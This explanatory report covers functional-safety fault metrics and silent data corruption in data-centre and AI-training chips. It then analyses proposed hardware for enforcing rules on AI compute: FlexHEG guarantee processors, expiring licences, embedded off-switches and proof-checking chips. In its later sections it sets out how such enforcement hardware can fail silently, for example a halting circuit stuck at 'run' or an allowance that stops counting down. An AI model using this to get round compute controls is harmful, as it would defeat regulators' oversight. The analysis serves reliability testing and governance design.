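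ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls a fault like the stuck comparator latent if neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it within a set time, commonly one drive. A latent fault in this sense causes a hazard only in combination with another fault. If a fault can cause a hazard by itself, the standard calls it a single-point fault when no mechanism guards that part, and a residual fault when a mechanism exists but misses it. The latent-fault metric is

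1 − λlatent / (λtotal − λsingle-point − λresidual)

where each λ is a failure rate for the safety-related hardware. A companion metric covers the more direct danger:

Single-point fault metric = 1 − (λsingle-point + λresidual) / λtotal

The targets depend on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. Level A has no targets, and those for level B are only recommendations.

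| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% |

The next table applies the metrics to an imaginary chip with invented failure rates. Lockstep and the memory code each catch 99 per cent of the faults they guard against, and start-up tests catch 90 per cent of the faults that would otherwise be latent.

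| Part | Total (FIT) | Residual (FIT) | Latent, no start-up tests (FIT) | Latent, with start-up tests (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main core | 40 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker core | 40 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Comparator | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory-checking circuit | 15 | 0 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Whole chip | 200 | 1.4 | 20.4 | 2.04 |

The single-point fault metric is 1 − 1.4/200, or 99.3 per cent, which meets the ASIL D target. Without start-up tests, the latent-fault metric is 1 − 20.4/198.6, or 89.7 per cent, just short of the ASIL D target. Start-up tests raise it to 99.0 per cent.

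If the designer left the comparator out of the start-up tests, the metric would still be 96.7 per cent. The comparator is a small part of the chip, so its faults hardly affect the metric, even though the protection of the main core depends on the comparator. A designer therefore has to check the coverage of each part as well as the overall figure.

The metric also does not account for how long a fault lasts. Over 10,000 hours of driving, an untested comparator has about a 1-in-20,000 chance of failing. A comparator failure followed by a fault in the main core would add only about 0.001 FIT on average, compared with 1.4 FIT from residual faults. Latent faults are therefore a minor danger in this chip if the failure rates are right, and the latent-fault target, like the airliner limits, is most useful when they are wrong.

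### How data centres found their faulty processors

Lockstep is impractical for most servers. Duplicating a block of logic and checking the results more than doubles its area and energy use, according to Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. They report that Google became aware of silent data corruption in 2016 or 2017. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) described a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines.

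Meta found about one faulty device in a thousand, whereas earlier research, which concentrated on errors from cosmic rays, had assumed about one fault in a million devices. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers more than a million processors at Alibaba and concludes that traditional techniques are ineffective at detecting these errors. Chatzopoulos and colleagues summarise the rate reported by all three companies as about one faulty processor in a thousand.

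Google's later figures cover defects of every kind that pass the manufacturer's tests. Mitra and colleagues put the number of defective chips at about 5,000 per million over their lifetime, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. Across 11 computing platforms, the rate of silent corruption ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. It has not improved materially in recent generations, although newer chips undergo more factory testing.

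A table lists how Google found its defective machines on one widely used platform. Each row counts only machines that the methods in the rows above had missed.

| Method | Defective machines found, per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A few days of tests before the machine starts work | 479 | 12% |
| Tests during its working life | 1,099 | 29% |
| Crash records and other suspicious events | 1,886 | 49% |
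| Checks built into important software | 393 | 10% |

Nearly half were found through their side effects. In one method, engineers look for operating-system crashes concentrated on a single core. They suspect a core if it accounts for at least 80 per cent of a machine's crashes, with five or more crashes in 30 days at three or more different places in the code. Crashes at only one place would suggest a software bug. Further tests showed that over 70 per cent of the suspect cores corrupted data silently, and fewer than 10 per cent were false alarms.

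Short tests miss so much partly because errors can be rare even on a faulty chip. In Google's tests of processors known to corrupt data, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every seven weeks. If the errors arrive at random, a day of the same tests has only a 2 per cent chance of catching a chip with that rate.

### Short tests and long tests at Meta

Meta uses two testing systems. Fleetscanner tests a machine while it is out of service for maintenance, such as a software upgrade or repair. Ripple runs very short tests alongside the machine's normal work. Dixit and colleagues compared them over about three years, using a large subset of one family of processor defects.

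| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a test | Minutes | Hundreds of milliseconds at most |
| Number of tests | 68 million in total | 2.5 billion a month |
| Testing time | 4 billion seconds in total | 100 million seconds a month |
| Share of detected faults it can find | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only it can find | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | About 15 days |

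Fleetscanner's testing time averaged about 110 million seconds a month over three years, about the same as Ripple's. Ripple is faster because it doesn't have to wait for maintenance, which allowed Fleetscanner to test each machine only about once every 180 days, according to Meta (2022). Ripple also finds some faults that appear only when a processor switches frequently between tests and other work.

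Ripple and Fleetscanner work much like partial and full tests of a shutdown valve. If a fault arises at a random time and one round of tests finds it, Fleetscanner alone leaves it hidden for 90 days on average. Adding Ripple cuts the average to 28 days for the faults that Fleetscanner can find. Chatzopoulos and colleagues give newer intervals of about 60 days for Fleetscanner and 7 days for Ripple, which would cut the average to about 10 days.

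The 93 and 77 per cent are shares of the faults found by at least one of the two systems, so they exclude any that both missed. If the two systems found faults independently, the number missed by both would be 23 × 7 / 70, or about 2 for every 100 found. But Meta adapted Ripple's tests from Fleetscanner's, so a fault that escapes one is more likely to escape the other, and the true number is probably higher. Google's experience supports this. Mitra and colleagues describe tests that seemed comprehensive because they were finding fewer and fewer bad chips, until further tests found many more.

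Meta has since added Hardware Sentinel, which looks for unusual patterns of software errors on individual cores without running any tests. Meta (2025) reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41 per cent.

### Faulty chips in AI training

Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of chips for months. The chips repeatedly exchange results, so one faulty chip can corrupt the work of all the others. Meta describes two common outcomes. A calculation may produce an invalid number that spreads until the whole cluster stops, or it may produce wrong values that look plausible, so training appears to progress for weeks or months without the model improving.

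The chip that causes this can be very hard to find. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) at the Chinese company ByteDance. Engineers there restarted one training job ten times from the same saved state. The error measure jumped at different points in six of the runs, and the other runs described in the paper looked normal. When the team repeated the work that had exposed each defective GPU, some gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds did not distinguish the defective GPUs from good ones. Adding detailed monitoring made two of the defective GPUs fail less often, probably because it changed the timing of the work.

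Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a system that repeats the exact training steps on two groups of GPUs with the same data. Fault-free GPUs give bit-for-bit identical results if the software always performs operations in the same order. A mismatch narrows the search to one group, and a finer comparison then identifies the defective GPU. The system has dealt with 40 incidents.

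Another ByteDance system, described in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), checks results while training continues. It uses mathematical shortcuts to spot suspicious results, then repeats those calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, or about one incident every eight days for a job with 10,000 GPUs. It slowed training by only 0.86 per cent. It is encouraging that other methods found only one further case after the system went into use, but those methods also miss faults.

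Lei and colleagues say that NVIDIA's offline diagnostic program finds about 70 per cent of faulty GPUs, which seems to conflict with the finding that standard tests miss more than 60 per cent. The figures may refer to different tests and different GPUs. Coverage depends on both the test and the defective chips used to measure it, so a buyer needs to know which chips a coverage figure came from.

The ByteDance studies also do not establish how many faults are present from the start. Of the cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked, 25 per cent appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service and 40 per cent appeared around a year later. They blame gradual wear, and say that error rates usually rise once a GPU starts to fail. Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* reports a belief that about 80 per cent of silent errors come from defects that factory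 tests missed. The date of the first observed error does not show when a defect arose, because the defect can be present for a year before the right data trigger it.

### Simulated coverage and real defects

Chip makers usually estimate a test's coverage by fault simulation. Software models the circuit with one fault in it, typically a point stuck at 0 or 1, and applies the test patterns. If the output differs from that of a fault-free circuit, the test has detected the fault. Coverage is the share of simulated faults detected, so it is weak evidence of how well the test detects defects that behave differently from those faults.

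Mitra and colleagues call stuck-at faults "grossly inaccurate" as a model of real defects. For one class of defect, they cite an estimate that simulated stuck-at faults cannot explain how tests caught over 90 per cent of the defective chips. The test patterns caught those chips largely by luck, so a high coverage figure is weak evidence about the remaining defects.

A small shortfall in coverage has a large effect. Suppose a fifth of all chips leave the production line defective. To keep defects to 500 per million chips sold, factory tests have to catch 99.8 per cent of the bad ones. If they catch 98 per cent, about 5,000 per million get through, which is Google's figure. (Some of Google's defects developed later, so the factory tests may have done better than that.)

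Simulation can still show which parts of a chip need protection most. Chatzopoulos and colleagues simulated about 225,000 defective processors and found that faults in simple integer adders were the least likely to corrupt results silently, because they usually crashed the program. Faults in vector units, which process several numbers at once, caused silent errors at rates several orders of magnitude higher. The study gives only relative rates. It assumes that all faults are stuck-at faults and that every logic gate is equally likely to be defective.

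*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU gate by gate and found that single-bit errors were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Simpler models that flip one bit at a time would therefore leave out most of these errors.

For cars, these findings cast more doubt on start-up tests than on lockstep. A lockstep comparator detects a wrong output whatever caused it, as long as the other core gives the right one. A start-up test has to trigger the fault to detect it, and a delay fault that needs a hot chip and a heavy workload may not appear when a cold car starts. But the fleet studies covered data-centre chips, so their failure rates do not apply directly to cars.

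### The chip makers' reply

The chip makers largely accept the criticism of factory tests. In Macieira and colleagues' paper, AMD's engineers explain that stuck-at tests are not designed to find small delays. Other tests look for slow signals, but they often use paths that have time to spare. Testing every critical path is impractical because a modern processor has too many, and which paths are critical depends on voltage and speed. Factory equipment also keeps voltage and temperature steadier than a working server does.

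AMD's engineers recommend combining tests in service with error-detecting circuits, because testing alone is unlikely to be enough. Intel offers an open-source test program that repeats a calculation at different times and on different cores, then compares the answers. Arm's contributor says diagnostic tests can help cut the number of parts that silently corrupt data from thousands per million to tens, and proposes on-chip sensors to deal with the rest. Google later estimated the rate at 1,000 per million, which suggests that the industry is still far from that level.

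Mitra and colleagues favour storing thorough test patterns in flash memory outside the chip and running them throughout the chip's life. In one design this took 1 per cent more chip area and 1 per cent more power, and reduced performance by 3 per cent while tests were running. Engineers can change the patterns when they discover a new kind of defect, which they cannot do with a fixed self-test. Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA already use versions of the idea. Better tests would take longer to run, because one promising method may need 10 to 100 times as many patterns. That is too slow for a factory that allows a few minutes per chip, but may be practical for a server that stays in use for years.

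## Proposed hardware for enforcing rules on AI computing

Several researchers have proposed hardware that would stop AI chips from doing work that breaks a rule, such as a limit on the computing used to train one model. It would be standby protection, and might have nothing to block for years if chip owners kept to the rules. As of late 2026 it exists only as designs and partial prototypes, so there are no service records to examine.

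### Programs that carry a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose chips that run a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. They use the term "provable contract" for secure hardware that checks an action against such a specification, and they would also have this hardware control drones, laboratory equipment and factories. An AI could write both the program and the proof. People would then have to trust the specification and the proof checker, but not the AI. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, and one existing checker has only about 300 lines of code.

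The hardware has to block any program whose proof is missing or wrong. The checker would run whenever somebody loaded a new program, but nearly all of those programs would presumably pass, which does not show that the checker can still block a bad one. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the system store a record of the proofs it has checked, to save time. A data centre that ran the same software for months would then rarely use the checker.

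### A second processor beside the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a simpler "guarantee processor", which would sit between the chip and the outside world. It could count the calculations that had gone into a model and block the next step once the total reached a limit. A demand on this safeguard would occur only when somebody tried to exceed the limit, which might never happen on a chip that only runs finished models for customers.

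*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the companion report on engineering, covers reliability in the most detail. It calls for a design that rarely raises false alarms and has little effect on how often the AI chips break down. It suggests running the same instructions on guarantee processors from different manufacturers and having them vote. Each unit could also send a frequent "all OK" signal, and staff would investigate any unit that missed one. The signal is meant to show that nobody has opened the enclosure, but it would also reveal a dead unit. It might not reveal a unit that still sends the signal but has lost its connection to the circuit that blocks the chip.

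Repairs are a harder problem, because opening the enclosure weakens its security. If each chip needed repair once in ten years, a sealed rack of 72 chips would need opening about every seven weeks. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working after a few failures. But spare AI chips do not help if the guarantee processor fails, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls a lone guarantee processor a single point of failure.

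### Licences that run out

The owner of a chip controls what reaches it and could block a regulator's command to switch off. Petrie and colleagues therefore regard the only reliable remote off-switch as an expiring licence, which makes the chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, sets out how this could work on existing chips:

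1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip and carries the regulator's digital signature.
3. It records the licence as used and adds the permitted number of clock cycles to an allowance.
4. It counts the allowance down as it works.
5. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly six days at two billion cycles a second. The chip could store several licences to avoid interruptions. It could also compare several usage meters and discard the remaining allowance if their readings differed, so a faulty meter would cause a visible stop.

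A later design builds the off-switch into the chip's circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling an essential piece of logic. Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on, and disables its logic when the allowance runs out.

In either version, the demand occurs when a licence runs out and is not replaced. This should almost never happen to an approved owner, so the chip would rarely have to stop. None of these proposals gives a demand rate, a failure rate or a proof test interval for the enforcement hardware.

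### What exists in late 2026

In April 2026 Ansari rated both FlexHEG and built-in off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use, but this covers only monitoring, not enforcement. Some other parts are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, checks the signature on its firmware when it starts and can prove its identity to another computer.

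Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that new chips with built-in enforcement hardware would replace older chips in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing machines could be quicker.

The U.S. Congress is considering a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which aims to detect smuggled chips by verifying where they are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia representatives told a sponsor of the bill that the company could implement it. Nvidia's trade association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". The version that a House committee passed in March lists periodic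 on-site audits among the acceptable methods (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). In mid-November, legislators were still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

The bill does not require an off-switch. An audit under the bill could confirm that a chip was at the right address without testing whether any enforcement hardware on the chip worked.

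### A proven design and a working chip

A proof about hardware can show that a chip cannot run a forbidden program if every part behaves as the proof's model specifies. Suppose the checker sends its decision along one wire, with a 1 for "run" and a 0 for "block". If the wire sticks at 1 in the chip's fourth year, the chip will run any program. The proof is still correct for the model, but the chip no longer matches the model, so checking the proof again would not reveal the fault. A processor can also make silent errors without visible damage, so even a flawless checking program may give the wrong answer.

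Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that a provable contract would make violations "provably physically impossible" is too strong for a device that can wear out. They partly acknowledge this difficulty by listing the gap between a physical system and its mathematical model as an unsolved problem. They also want to extend John von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable components.

A designer could include broken parts in the model and prove, for example, that no single fault lets a forbidden program through. The protection would then depend on how likely a second fault is before somebody finds the first, which depends on the failure rate and the test interval. Formal proof is most useful against design errors, because a mistake in the checker's logic would affect every chip from the first day and a periodic test might never trigger it.

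### A fleet of 100,000 modules

Suppose 100,000 modules each enforce the rules on one AI chip, and hidden failures that leave a module unable to block anything occur at 100 FIT. After five years (43,800 hours) without a test, the expected number of failed modules is

100,000 × 0.0000001 × 43,800 = 438

A test challenge could reveal these failures. The tester submits a program with a deliberately false proof, or a job that exceeds the limit, and confirms that the module blocks it. If monthly challenges find every fault and staff replace the failed modules at once, the expected number just before each test is

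100,000 × 0.0000001 × 730 = 7.3

These figures cover random failures only, and random failure rates do not describe deliberate tampering.

The table compares other arrangements. A module with three voting processors fails when two of them would wrongly allow a forbidden job. Each processor has the same failure rate of 100 FIT, and the last row assumes that 5 per cent of failures affect all three.

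| Arrangement | Failed modules at the end of five years |
|---|---|
| One processor, no tests | 438 |
| One processor, monthly challenges that find every fault | 7 at most |
| One processor, monthly challenges that find 90% of faults | about 50 |
| Three voting processors with independent failures, no tests | about 6 |
| Three voting processors with some shared failures, no tests | about 27 |

Voting without tests does nearly as well as perfect monthly tests if the processors fail independently. Using processors from different manufacturers would make independent failures more likely.

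A challenge tests only the path it uses. Sending a program with no proof tests whether the module rejects a missing proof, but not whether it rejects a false one. The tester also has to confirm that the chip did not run the program, because a module could report a refusal while its blocking circuit was stuck. A test can also leave the protection disabled, as happened at Buncefield. If one challenge in 10,000 left a module in a test mode until the following month, about ten modules would be in that state at any time, more than the seven expected from random failures.

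Over five years without testing, each module would have a PFDavg of 0.0022. This is in the SIL 2 band and is good for a single device, but hundreds of modules in the fleet would still have failed. How much this matters depends on the rule. Petrie's embedded off-switches are mainly meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A training job on 1,000 chips chosen at random would include only about four with failed modules, and the working modules would still block the job. But if a rule forbids a model small enough to run on one chip, one failed module is enough for someone to break it. Regular testing is therefore much more important for such a rule than for a limit on large training runs.

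### Faults that stop the chip and faults that do not

A blocker only has to act when a forbidden job arrives, so ordinary work continues as usual if it loses the ability to act. A chip with an expiring licence needs a steady supply of valid permissions to keep working, and many faults interrupt that supply. The table shows how several faults affect a licensed chip.

| Fault | Effect | Does it reveal itself? |
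|---|---|---|
| The chip cannot receive licences | It stops when its allowance runs out | Yes |
| The signature check rejects every licence | It stops when its allowance runs out | Yes |
| The allowance does not count down | It keeps running on an old licence | No |
| The signature check accepts anything | It runs normally | No |
| The halting circuit is stuck at "run" | It runs with or without a licence | No |

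Like Salem's undervoltage attachment, a licensed chip fails safe when it loses its supply, but not under every fault. A fault could still let it run without a licence, and nobody would notice while valid licences kept arriving.

Suppose 90 of the 100 FIT now stop the chip and the other 10 leave it running. The fleet would have about 79 unnecessary stops a year. After five years without tests, about 44 chips could run without a licence, compared with 438 failed blockers. The 90/10 split is illustrative, and a real one would need the kind of component-by-component analysis that manufacturers do for pressure transmitters.

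In Petrie's embedded design, every allowance starts at zero, so an operator could test for some of the remaining faults by trying a small calculation after each restart, before loading a licence. A correct result would reveal a fault. This test would not show whether the allowance counts down, but the regulator could check that by issuing a very short licence and seeing whether the chip stopped on time. In the firmware version, a licence for 10¹² cycles would last about eight minutes at two billion cycles a second. The operator would have to run this second test between jobs, because one stopped chip can interrupt the work of thousands of chips.

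When a chip has thousands of security blocks, a successful stop shows only that at least one of them worked. An integrated test of the Deepwater Horizon's control units had the same limitation. Random failures are unlikely to disable every block on a chip, so undetected failures of individual blocks matter less than undetected failures did on the Deepwater Horizon. A mistake common to all the blocks would be more serious. Petrie suggests using several different block designs on each chip, mainly for security, and this would also limit the damage from such a mistake.

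### The cost of false shutdowns

Large AI systems already stop often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report that training Llama 3 on 16,000 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. At 90 FIT per chip, licence hardware would have added about two more interruptions. Security blocks should also add little to the chip's own failure rate. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5 per cent of an H100, so they would raise its failure rate by about the same percentage if faults were proportional to area.

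An interruption in licensing could do far more harm, because it could stop every chip at once. Suppose chips renew their licences daily and the licensing service fails for three days. All 100,000 chips would stop if licences lasted two days, but none would stop if they lasted seven, because each chip would have at least six days left when the service failed. However, a seven-day licence lets a chip run for up to a week after the regulator decides to stop it. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. Petrie and Aarne discuss an example with three-month licences, which would tolerate much longer outages but could delay a stop by three months. Permanent loss of the regulator's signing keys would eventually disable the whole fleet, so Petrie also calls for backup copies of the keys in several places.

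A false alarm from the tamper sensors could be worse for an individual owner, since some FlexHEG designs would permanently disable the chip. At 100 FIT, false alarms would destroy about 88 chips a year in the fleet of 100,000. Nobody can fully test the destructive response on a chip that must stay in use, so the reliability of that response would have to be estimated from tests on sample chips.

Regulators could make false shutdowns less disruptive by letting a chip do some work after its licence expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes reduced capacity as an alternative to a complete stop, and Ansari cites a scheme in which performance falls to 1 per cent. An owner would notice a hundredfold slowdown almost as quickly as a stop. Petrie and colleagues also consider a permanent right to run approved models at full speed. If a chip ran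 only approved models, its licence could expire, or its licence hardware could fail, without anyone noticing until the owner tried to use the chip for other work.
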